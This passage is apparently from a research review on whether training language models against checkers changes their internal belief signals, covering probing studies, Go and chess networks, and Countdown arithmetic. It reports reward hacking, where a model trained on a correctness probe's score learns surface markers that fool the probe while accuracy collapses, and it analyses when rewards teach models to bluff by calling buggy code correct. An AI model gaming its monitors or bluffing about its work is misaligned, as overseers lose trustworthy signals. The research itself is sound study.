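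This result has two possible explanations. The professor's view may have been more prominent than the model's own belief about the solution. Or the remark may have changed that belief, since a professor's answer is good evidence in ordinary text and the model had no evidence that this professor was unreliable. The methods also read the model's judgement before it could work through the problem, so deferring may have been sensible for a small model. Accuracy falls in both cases, so an experimenter would need other tests to tell them apart. They could check whether a probe trained with correct labels still finds the right answer when the remark is present, and whether the model's judgement recovers when it is told that the professor guesses.

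The second test used political statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each was labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were left-wing, every method's labels agreed more with political leaning, as they should. When it asked which were factually correct, the labels still agreed more with political leaning for every method except combinations of several directions taken from the activations. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, so a few correct labels from an easy subject were not enough to single out the truth.

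Canavan and colleagues suggest that political leaning is more salient to the model than factual correctness. But an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of the statements are accurate, which would leave little truth signal to find. The factual labels are also fact-checkers' judgements. The test shows that a label-free method can return a feature other than the intended one, but it does not compare the model's own belief with a popular error.

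A third experiment, on Llama 3.1 70B, undermines the use of confidence as a sign of belief. The researchers mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would score the solutions near the extremes and the opinions near the middle, but the label-free methods and the probe trained on the easy task gave the opinions scores nearly as extreme as those for the arithmetic. Burns proposed that confidence on questions where people are undecided could be a sign of the model's own belief, but it could instead come from a political feature.

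### The missing comparison with trained models

Before any outcome reward, a model's activations can carry separate signals for the truth and for what someone would say, and the truth signal is not reliably the more salient one. However, this evidence comes from different kinds of models. The role-playing study, which found the clearest separation, used models that had post-training, while the planted opinions come from a model that had none.

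The direct test would be to apply the probes and the label-free methods to one model, train it against a checker, and apply them again. A search found no such before-and-after comparison with reinforcement learning. The professor test would suit it well, because an experimenter can make the professor wrong as often as needed without having to find popular errors. Training a second copy on human ratings would show whether any change came from the checker or from reinforcement learning in general.

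The closest evidence comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who compared T5-11B with T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the same model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their label-free methods tended to return a character's planted opinion in both models, but in the instruction-tuned one the effect was as clear only when the character repeated the opinion several times. Instruction tuning may have made the planted opinion less prominent, but it trains a model on example answers, not on rewards.

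## Go and chess programs trained on human games or on results

In board games, researchers can compare two networks of the same design that learned the same game, one by predicting the moves people made and the other by playing against itself and learning from who won. No such comparison exists yet for language models. Although a move is not a claim, choosing a good one depends on estimating which side would then be ahead, and strong human players sometimes get that wrong.

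### One network design, trained two ways

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained a program called AlphaGo Zero from random starting weights, without any human games. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move, $p$, and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Training repeats three steps:

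1. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses the network to try out likely continuations, and turns the results into better move probabilities, $\pi$.
2. The program plays a whole game against itself with those probabilities. The rules then determine the winner, $z$, which is +1 or −1.
3. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

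This pulls $v$ towards the actual result and $p$ towards the moves that the search preferred. The last term keeps the weights small.

For comparison, the team trained an identical network on amateur games from the KGS Go server. The loss was the same, except that $\pi$ put all its weight on the move the human player made and $z$ was the result of the human game. They then tested the networks on professional games:

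| Network | Top choice matches the professional's move | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks of layers | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. One would expect this if a network learns which moves people play by imitating them, and which moves win by training on results.

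The last column is less reliable. It gives the mean squared error in predicting the winners of professional games, on a scale where calling every game even would score 0.25. The self-taught networks had the lower error. A sentence in the paper's main text states the opposite, but the table is clear. The comparison also put the human-trained network at a disadvantage, because the team gave the winner term in its training loss only a hundredth of the usual weight to stop the network memorising the results of a limited set of games.

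AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games, picked the professional's exact move 49.0% of the time, presumably because professionals often play the best move. Agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a network imitates them. AlphaGo Zero also found five common human corner sequences by itself, and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known.

Search also raised the rating of the larger self-taught network, from 3,055 when it played its most probable move to 5,185. On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. A probe of a single pass through the network therefore measures a much worse estimate than the one the network produces with search. The same could be true of a probe of a language model that has not yet worked through a problem.

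### Human concepts without human games

AlphaZero applies the same self-play method to chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether and when human chess concepts appear in its activations during training. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine with hand-written rules for scoring features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote another 116 for more specific features, such as whether a side can capture the opponent's queen.

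The researchers calculated each concept's value in up to 100,000 positions from human games. They trained a linear probe to predict that value from AlphaZero's activations, at every layer and at many points in training. A penalty on the probe's weights forced it to use only a few activations. For concepts with a range of values, they measured the probe's accuracy on new positions by $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. They ran the same probes on the raw board input, to see what the network's computation added, and on random numbers, to check that the probes could not fit just any data.

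Many concepts became much easier to read from the network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, the probe's accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000, and levelled off at about 128,000. An accuracy of 0.75 means the probe's squared error is a quarter of what it would be if it always guessed the average. The researchers could also read whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network was representing the other side's next move before any search.

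Another test used the same concepts to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of who would win. The number and value of the pieces mattered first, from around 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the piece values implied by the network's estimate were close to those that beginners learn. Training on results had led the network to the human view on a question where people are roughly right.

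Some probes failed, and those for concepts involving pawns generally did badly. For example, they could hardly read the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a side's bishop. A failure may come from the probe, since a penalty limits it to a few activations, which makes information spread over many squares harder to read. It may also come from how the concept is defined. Stockfish's "threats" score depends on both which threats exist and how much weight each one gets, and AlphaZero might represent the threats but weigh them differently.

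The errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score were more informative. In 12 of the worst, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because its search looks further ahead in the middle of an exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it directly. Although the probe was trained on Stockfish's labels, in these positions it seems to have returned something closer to AlphaZero's own assessment. Examining individual errors revealed this mismatch, which is the sort an experimenter would look for between a model's belief and the view reflected in the probe's labels.

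McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. But these concepts appeared without any human data, which matters more for the question of imitation. If an experimenter found the concept of king safety in a language model trained on chess books, its presence alone would not show whether the model had copied it from people or worked it out.

AlphaZero's chess openings show why disagreement with human players is also hard to interpret. Human players long considered the Berlin defence, one of Black's replies to a popular opening called the Ruy Lopez, slightly worse than the traditional pawn move to a6, but modern grandmasters think highly of it. Of four AlphaZero training runs, two ended with a strong preference for the Berlin (92.8% and 88.9%) and two for the pawn move (89.2% and 85.8%). According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major theoretical difference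 between the two moves. When two moves are about equally good, game results don't favour either, and a chance difference between runs can decide whether the network's choice looks conventional.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed on the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with a worse line that it rejected. They then found the sparsest list of weights $v$ satisfying

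$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at move $t$ of the chosen and rejected lines. The idea is that $v$ points towards whatever made the chosen line better. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

The team filtered the candidate concepts in two steps. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly chose different moves from the full version, trained it on positions showing the concept, and checked whether it then matched the full version on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was novel, they recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and 17,184 from human games, and kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from its own games. This removed 27.1%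 of the remainder, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

The novelty filter is only an indirect test of whether a pattern is new to people. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero, so the filter identifies patterns that are more typical of the positions AlphaZero reaches than of those humans reach. A grandmaster might understand such a pattern but rarely get the chance to use it. The study with people was a better test of novelty.

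Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
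| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each phase and the fourth had 16. Together they solved 13 of 52 before and 24 of 52 after. In one position, most players would capture with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The grandmasters often agreed with AlphaZero's ideas once they saw the analysis. One called a pawn advance in front of the king "not natural".

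The sample is small, and no group of players practised on ordinary puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied between puzzles. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games as a co-author of the probing study. The larger problem is that answers were scored against AlphaZero's moves, so a player who learned what AlphaZero tends to do, without believing that it was right, would also score higher. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one, which counted as wrong. Checking the moves with an independent engine would have helped distinguish learning about chess from learning to predict AlphaZero.

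The study also included a causal test, although it used known concepts. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a standard strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. The improvement was largest for directions that had also passed an accuracy test on new positions.

### A network built to make human moves

Maia is the chess counterpart of the human-trained Go network, but its only purpose is to match human play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced it as a model that can match players at different skill levels, and extended the work to predicting human errors. According to *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), Maia derives from AlphaZero's framework, but it learned from human games on the website Lichess and chooses moves without tree search.

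A network like this might also represent the better move. Suppose average players usually take a pawn in some position and lose a knight as a result. Maia should predict the capture, either because it has learned only that such players take pawns, or because it represents both that the capture loses a knight and that average players overlook this. Applying McGrath and colleagues' probes to Maia in positions where the usual human move is a mistake would help distinguish these possibilities. In a single network that covers several skill levels, changing the level should change the predicted move but not the best move. A feature that tracked the best move at every level would be good evidence that imitation alone can produce something like a belief of the network's own.

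Human moves are also an imperfect record of what people think. Schut and colleagues note that people choose safer moves when short of time or energy, and complicate drawn positions in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. Even if a network predicts human moves perfectly, its predictions can differ from the moves people would say are best.

### What a winning player can leave out

Training to win might also make a network represent less of the world. This worry arose from experiments on Othello, a board game in which players capture opposing discs by enclosing them in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. Researchers could recover the state of the board from its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated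 the experiment with seven language models and reported recovering the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision.

The original experiments used both championship games and synthetic games of random legal moves. The model trained on championship games appeared to represent the board much less accurately, and some readers concluded that it had lost part of its world model by learning to play well. A plausible mechanism is that a network predicting every legal move needs to know the colour of almost every disc, since any of them may determine whether a move is legal. A network predicting a strong player's move can ignore parts of the board where no strong player would go.

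But both versions learned by predicting the next move in a transcript rather than from winning, and the championship version was imitating good players. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that Othello-GPT's objective differs from that of AlphaZero, which learns to win. The amount of data could also explain the gap, because a computer can generate random games without limit and championship records are scarce. The comparison is better evidence about how the choice of games affects a world model than about the effect of reward.

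The theoretical argument is stronger. A learner rewarded only for winning gains nothing from information that never affects the result. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, a perfect player would press it and need to know nothing else. Chess endgame tables are a partial example, since they list the correct result for every position with a few pieces but contain no concept of king safety. AlphaZero may show a trace of the effect. In well-trained versions, McGrath and colleagues could read threats and the difference in piece counts best from the early layers, and much less well from later ones. They suggest that the network either used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that linear probes cannot read.

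In practice, training stops long before networks reach perfect play, and a large language model has enough capacity to keep knowledge it does not need for its current reward. A small model trained to copy a large one for a single task would be more likely to lose that knowledge. If the argument holds, outcome reward would make the model's own belief more salient on claims that affect the score, but would not support its other estimates.

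### How far the comparison carries over

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had no imitated human views that training on results could displace, and it gained nothing by predicting people. A language model starts with human views it learned by imitation, and it continues to need them to work out what its users mean.

The closest match to a language model is AlphaGo Master, which learned from human games first and then improved through self-play, using the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master also relied on hand-designed input features and fast simulated games, so a lasting handicap from early imitation may not be the reason it lost. Silver and colleagues report how well AlphaGo Zero and a network trained only on human games predicted professional moves, but they give no such figure for AlphaGo Master. Measuring its accuracy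 before and after self-play would have shown whether training on results reduces imitation that a program has already learned.

Grading in these games is also close to perfect, because the rules determine who won and there is no answer key that could contain a popular error. Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards fits these games better than it fits most of the work language models do. Each game's result also gives a training signal for every position in it, so there is no large set of unchecked positions where the network could fall back on human opinion.

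Even in Go and chess, the training signal is only the result of a game that the program played against itself. AlphaZero rates a position as winning if it would usually win from there, but perfect play might lead to a different result. It gets no signal from positions that never arise in its games, and Schut and colleagues cite work suggesting that deliberately altered positions can mislead it.

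## Arithmetic with an exact checker

A puzzle whose answer a program can check without error is the closest thing a language model has to a game with a definite winner. In Countdown, the player gets three or four small numbers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For example, if the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can evaluate any equation and check which numbers it uses, so the grading doesn't depend on an answer key that could be wrong.

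Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, probed a small language model before and after training it against this checker, a comparison that most probing studies lack. The report is a Stanford course project and has not been peer reviewed. They started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model already trained on worked Countdown solutions, and trained it for 100 steps. The checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else.

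Their algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem, whereas GRPO includes the attempt itself in that average. The two differences are proportional, so both methods reinforce the same answers. Accuracy on 50 test problems rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

### Correctness became easier to read

Yeung and Ramaswamy sampled the model's attempts at 406 problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data. They recorded activations at the marker that ends the reasoning, at confident phrases such as "this works" and "verified", and at random neutral positions. For each version of the model, they fitted a separate linear probe on a middle layer to predict whether the next answer the model wrote would be correct.

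| Where the probe reads | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident phrases | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Neutral positions | 0.562 | 0.562 |

These figures come from the report's tables; its abstract gives 0.912 and 0.982 for the end of the reasoning. At that position, the probe misordered about one in ten pairs of right and wrong answers before training and about one in fifty afterwards. The model's confident phrases became slightly less informative about whether its answer was right.

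Some of this separation is possible without training a probe, since a random direction in the activations reached an AUROC of up to 0.74. A probe trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.5. The gain remained when Yeung and Ramaswamy compared only attempts at the same problem, where the average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.927. Without this restriction, the probe could also succeed by recognising hard problems, on which the model usually fails.

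The probe fitted before training scored 0.953 when applied unchanged to the trained model. That was close to the new probe's score and higher than the old probe's score on the original model, so the direction had not rotated much. This may not hold for other training runs. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites work by Nabi in which GRPO preserved the accuracy of a refitted probe but rotated its direction.

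Training against a checker therefore made a correctness signal easier for a probe to read. It is less clear whether the model became better at judging its work or its work became easier to judge, because the versions before and after training wrote different reasoning. If successful attempts now end with a check that reaches the target, while failed ones stop without one, a probe would separate them more easily even if nothing else had changed. A better test would have both versions read the same fixed set of attempts, with a new probe trained for each version.

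### Right answers that turned wrong

Yeung and Ramaswamy also looked for hidden knowledge, meaning a correct answer that the model represents internally but does not state. They cite a claim by Yuan and colleagues that this occurs in models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. They tested for it using outputs in which the model gave one answer and then others. Given the numbers 76, 61, 49 and 62 and a target of 96, the model first wrote (62 + 61) − 76 + 49, which is correct, and then replaced it with (76 × 61) / 49, which is about 94.6 and leaves out 62.

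A second probe read the activations at the start of each answer:

| First answer → last answer | Outputs | Mean probe score at first answer | Mean probe score at last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2,983 | 0.874 | 0.823 |
| Right → wrong | 490 | 0.856 | 0.154 |
| Wrong → right | 150 | 0.156 | 0.580 |
| Wrong → wrong | 1,835 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

In the 490 outputs that changed from a right answer to a wrong one, the score fell almost to the level of outputs that were wrong throughout. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the model kept no hidden record of the correct answer.

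The probe, however, was trained to predict whether the answer about to appear is correct, so a low score before a wrong answer is a correct prediction. Testing whether the model still represented its first equation as right would require a probe trained to detect that, applied while the model wrote the second equation. The low score could even support the opposite reading, that the activations represented the second answer as probably wrong and the model wrote it anyway.

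Outputs with more than one answer are also an accident of the evaluation. During training, generation always stopped after one answer, so the reward never acted on a second. Yeung and Ramaswamy traced the extra answers to a mismatch in how the evaluation software handled the symbol that marks the end of a text. When they repeated the training with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the size at which Yuan and colleagues reported concealment, only 0.075% of outputs had more than one answer, which was too few to repeat the test.

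### Whether the model uses the signal

Next they tested whether the probe's direction affects the model's output, and found no causal effect. At the end of the reasoning, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations and let the model continue. For comparison, they did the same with a random direction of the same size. The model got 57.7% of 97 attempts right with nothing added, 51.5% to 59.8% with the probe's direction, depending on strength, and 54.6% to 63.9% with the random direction.

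The test could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points. With 97 attempts, the standard error is about five points for each accuracy and about seven for the difference between two, if the samples are independent. Accuracy is also an odd outcome to measure, because by the end of the reasoning the model has usually settled on an equation, and strengthening its sense that the equation is right would not improve the arithmetic. If the model uses that sense as a signal, it should stop searching when the signal is high and keep searching when it is low.

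Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied when models trained to write long reasoning before answering should stop. They split the reasoning wherever the model changed course, at words such as "wait" or "double-check", and had another language model mark each intermediate answer right or wrong. A small probe then predicted those marks from the activations. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model got 88.6% right. When the researchers cut the reasoning off as soon as the probe's estimate passed 0.9, accuracy was the same and the model wrote 19% less. At a threshold of 0.85, it wrote about 24% less and got 88.2%. The model therefore kept reasoning well after the probe could detect from its activations that it had the answer, so it used that signal poorly, if at all.

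### When the probe becomes the reward

A probe that ranks a right attempt above a wrong one about 98% of the time looks like an easy substitute for a checker. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested this by replacing the checker's reward with the probe's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, which they refreshed each round. They ran training twice, once from the model that had already trained against the checker and once from the earlier version.

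| Starting model | Probe's score | Checker's score in training | Accuracy of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training against the checker | 0.452 → 0.991 | 0.572 → 0.321 | 55.0% → 23.6% |
| Before training against the checker | 0.471 → 0.990 | 0.298 → 0.166 | 29.0% → 7.3% |

First-answer accuracy fell by 31 points in the first run and 22 in the second. The report's summary gives the losses as 25 and 22 points, but its figure for the first run is the loss on the checker's score. In that run, the probe's score and the checker's score rose and fell together for about 30 steps, then diverged.

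The model had learned to write in a style that the probe associated with success. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. The share of outputs with at least three markers rose from 15% before the change of reward to 100% in the second run. The markers' correlation with correct answers fell from a modest 0.32 in ordinary training to 0.03. On the puzzle with 97, 11 and 46, the new model wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice.

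So the direction that separated right from wrong answers well was partly a direction for tidy writing. The probe's AUROC did not reveal this, because tidy writing and correct arithmetic were correlated in the data. The same could happen with a probe for a model's beliefs. If developers rewarded a model for scoring well on a truth probe, it might learn to produce whatever else the probe detects.

After this training, pushing along the probe's direction at one of the three strengths tested raised accuracy by 8.3 points more than pushing along a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy read this as a sign that the training had made the probe's direction causal. Pushing along a different correctness direction, which the reward had not targeted, had no such effect. But at twice that strength, accuracy was 5.2 points lower with the probe's direction than with the random one, and the samples were as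 small as before.

Two milder uses of the probe did not cause a collapse. In one, the reward was the checker's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong equation could not receive more than 0.1. In the other, the checker set the rewards, but only the four of eight attempts that the probe scored highest counted in the update. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, but the gains could be due to chance. *Drop the Act* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a fixed probe on a separate frozen model can only keep or cancel a checker's reward. Its purpose is to discourage reasoning that continues after the answer is settled.

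Evidence is mixed on how well probes remain reliable when training uses their scores. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Fel and colleagues found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even if its score is part of the training, provided no gradient passes through the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy used the score only as a reward, and their probe still failed, perhaps because its score was the entire reward.

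### Reasoning models compared with an ordinary one

Zhang and colleagues also compared the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. On MATH problems, a probe predicted whether an answer was correct much better for the reasoning model than for the chat model. Reinforcement learning did not produce this difference, although the difference looks like a larger version of the Countdown result. The reasoning model is *distilled*, meaning its developers trained it to imitate reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to supervised training on long reasoning.

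DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so its text may show habits that the reward encouraged, such as checking an answer twice. The smaller model could have acquired a readable correctness signal from that text without receiving a reward. The reasoning model also writes much more before it answers, which leaves more evidence in the text and activations. Zhang and colleagues probed one model trained with reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B, but had no earlier version to compare it with.

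The signal was also somewhat specific to its subject. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on school arithmetic scored 0.80 on MATH but 0.56 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.63 on the puzzles, and one trained on the puzzles themselves scored only 0.67.

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, found a similar boundary with a method that needs no labels. Their score measures how far a model's activations move from one token to the next, with more weight on the layers that are most active at that moment. In reasoning models, correct answers tended to score higher than incorrect ones, and the gap was large in mathematics and physics and small in history and law. The gap was mostly absent in non-reasoning models, including one specialised in mathematics. In many cases, the number of tokens in an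 answer predicted correctness nearly as well as the score did, though for one model the score still predicted correctness among answers of similar length.

### What a reader of the text can tell

A probe on activations shows something about a model's internal state only if it detects more than what can be learned from the visible text. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not compare their probe with a classifier that reads the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token.

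The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read the activations just before the final-answer line. An audit showed that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. A probe at the end of a Countdown trace has the same weakness.

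Kirin therefore repeated the test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. The probe predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.758. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same tokens, scored about the same, at 0.770. But when Kirin graded each answer by the first conclusion it reached instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose to 0.777.

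A second set of 1,164 harder questions gave clearer results. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe picked the right one in 74% of 73 pairs, DeBERTa in 72%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in 75%. All three may have relied on how early an answer reached its conclusion. Across a larger set of pairs, the wrong answer usually concluded sooner, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. The activations did predict success, but much of the same information was also in the text.

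Kirin's study also compares Ouro-RLTT with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the same model before further reinforcement learning. On the same questions, the probe picked the right answer from a pair 72% of the time in Ouro-RLTT and 57% of the time in the earlier model. But the earlier model finished fewer than half its answers, and its opening tokens contained little reasoning, so the gap may have nothing to do with the reward.

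In the more useful comparison, both models read the same finished answers from maths, coding, logic and other subjects, and a probe ranked the answers by quality. Probes trained on the later model worked almost as well on the earlier model as its own probes, scoring within 0.028 of them. Kirin concludes that the models share this structure and that reinforcement learning did not create it. This comparison is close to the control that the Countdown study lacked, and the gain disappeared when both models read the same text. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't refute the Countdown result, but it favours the explanation that training changed what the model wrote.

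### No popular answer to compete with

Even a clean rise in the Countdown probe's score would not settle whether outcome reward makes a model's own belief more salient than the human view it imitates. People have no opinion about whether 97 − 46 + 11 makes 62 until they work it out, and then they all agree. The model's own estimate, its prediction of what a careful person would say, and its prediction of the checker's verdict are the same for every equation, so a probe trained on correctness could be detecting any of the three.

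Judging one's own answer also differs from holding a view on a disputed claim. A model could predict that its answers on the unit distance conjecture will usually be marked right, because they match the textbooks, while assigning the conjecture itself a low probability. A probe for "this answer is correct", trained on labels from the same textbooks, would then give a high score to the popular error.

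Factual questions are a closer test, because people do hold views on them. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO on factual questions, rewarding only correct answers and allowing no written reasoning. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on example answers raised Qwen's accuracy only to 23.7%. The gains carried over to other question sets from which overlapping facts had been removed, except for a very hard set on which no method helped.

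Most of the improvement came from facts that the models could already produce occasionally. One or two answers from a trained model were often as good as the best of 16 or 32 from the original, but the original usually caught up when it had 256 tries. Training fixed about 52% of the original model's failures on questions it had answered correctly in 9 to 16 of 128 samples, but only 6–13% on questions it had answered correctly in none of them. Yet training only on the questions with no correct samples, about 18% of the data, produced about 83% of the full gain, because a right answer eventually appeared and the reward reinforced it. This weakens the objection that a reward cannot bring out what a model seldom says.

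Those results are about the model's answers and don't show which internal signal the training favoured. The rare right answer might be the model's own estimate, previously outweighed by a common mistake, or it might be what better-informed people write. Both would earn the reward, because the answer keys contain what informed people accept.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tracked, across the stages of a model's training, how the model takes account of a poster's social status when judging their claims. In the deep layers of the original model, the direction for status pointed partly away from the direction for "false". This opposition disappeared after *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Later stages strengthened the effect of status on the model's internal reading but did not create it.

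*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same timing when it tested whether a model keeps track of information given earlier in its input. In OLMo-2-7B, a probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through training on preferred answers and against checkers. In a related model, the rate of correct recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps of GRPO on coding problems, while a refitted probe showed no trend.

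Neither study probed a model's belief about a disputed fact, but their timing is relevant to the Countdown result. Yeung and Ramaswamy's "before" model had already had supervised fine-tuning, and its probe scored 0.904. Much of the signal may have formed during that fine-tuning, but they did not report a score for the model before it.

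## A reward that can check only one of two verdicts

An exact checker can mark every Countdown equation right or wrong, but many checkers can confirm only one of two verdicts. Suppose a model must judge whether a short program is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it can supply a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails, which a grader can confirm by running the program. If it answers CORRECT, no set of tests can confirm the answer, because the program might still fail on an untested input. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with this kind of reward and then probed the ones that had learned to give the wrong verdict.

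Bottman and Oblomkov give the model a fixed reward $b$ for answering CORRECT, whether or not the program is correct. Answering BUGGY earns a reward $r$ if the model's counterexample works and nothing if it fails. Without the fixed reward, CORRECT would never earn anything, and training would push the model towards calling every program buggy. But the model can also get $b$ by calling a buggy program correct, which they call a bluff. They call the alternative, answering BUGGY with a counterexample, an attempt. They measure honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy.

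### When a bluff earns more than the truth

Let $p$ be the share of attempts whose counterexample works. On a buggy program, a bluff earns $b$ every time and an attempt earns $pr$ on average. If $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the group's expected average reward is $[kb+(n-k)pr]/n$, and the two kinds of answer differ from it by

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{attempt}}=\frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

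The number of bluffs changes the size of these advantages but not their sign. On average, training therefore favours bluffing when $pr/b$ is below 1 and honesty when it is above 1.

One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, started with $p=0.735$, and $b$ was 0.3. In one run $r$ was 0.204, so an attempt earned 0.15 on average and $pr/b$ was 0.5. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected average is 0.225, so bluffs earn 0.075 more than average and attempts 0.075 less. The model called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training and none after 20 steps. In another run $r$ was 0.817, so an attempt earned 0.60 on average and $pr/b$ was 2. Attempts in the same mixed group would earn 0.15 more than average. After 100 steps of this run, the model called 74% of buggy programs buggy.

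This comparison doesn't depend on how sure the model is that a program has a bug. A model that recognises every buggy program but rarely finds an input that breaks it has a low $p$, so this reward teaches it to call those programs correct.

### The pull from programs that really are correct

The second run got worse before it got better, with honesty falling to about 50% in the first 20 steps. The simple comparison leaves out the correct programs in the training set. On those, CORRECT is the right answer and the reward reinforces it, and some of that push carries over to the buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition for a single training step to raise honesty:

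$$\tilde p\,r>b+s\,c\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}.$$

Dividing both sides by $b$ gives a threshold like the one in the simple comparison, except that it is $1+\kappa$ instead of 1, where $\kappa$ is the last term divided by $b$. The other symbols mean:

- $W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how undecided the model is on the buggy and the correct programs. If the model answers BUGGY with probability $h$, a program adds $h(1-h)$. An even split adds 1/4, and a unanimous verdict adds nothing, because GRPO then has no rival verdict to compare it with.
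- $\tilde p$ is the success rate of attempts, with the undecided programs counting for more.
- $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on correct programs. In the code task it equals $b$.
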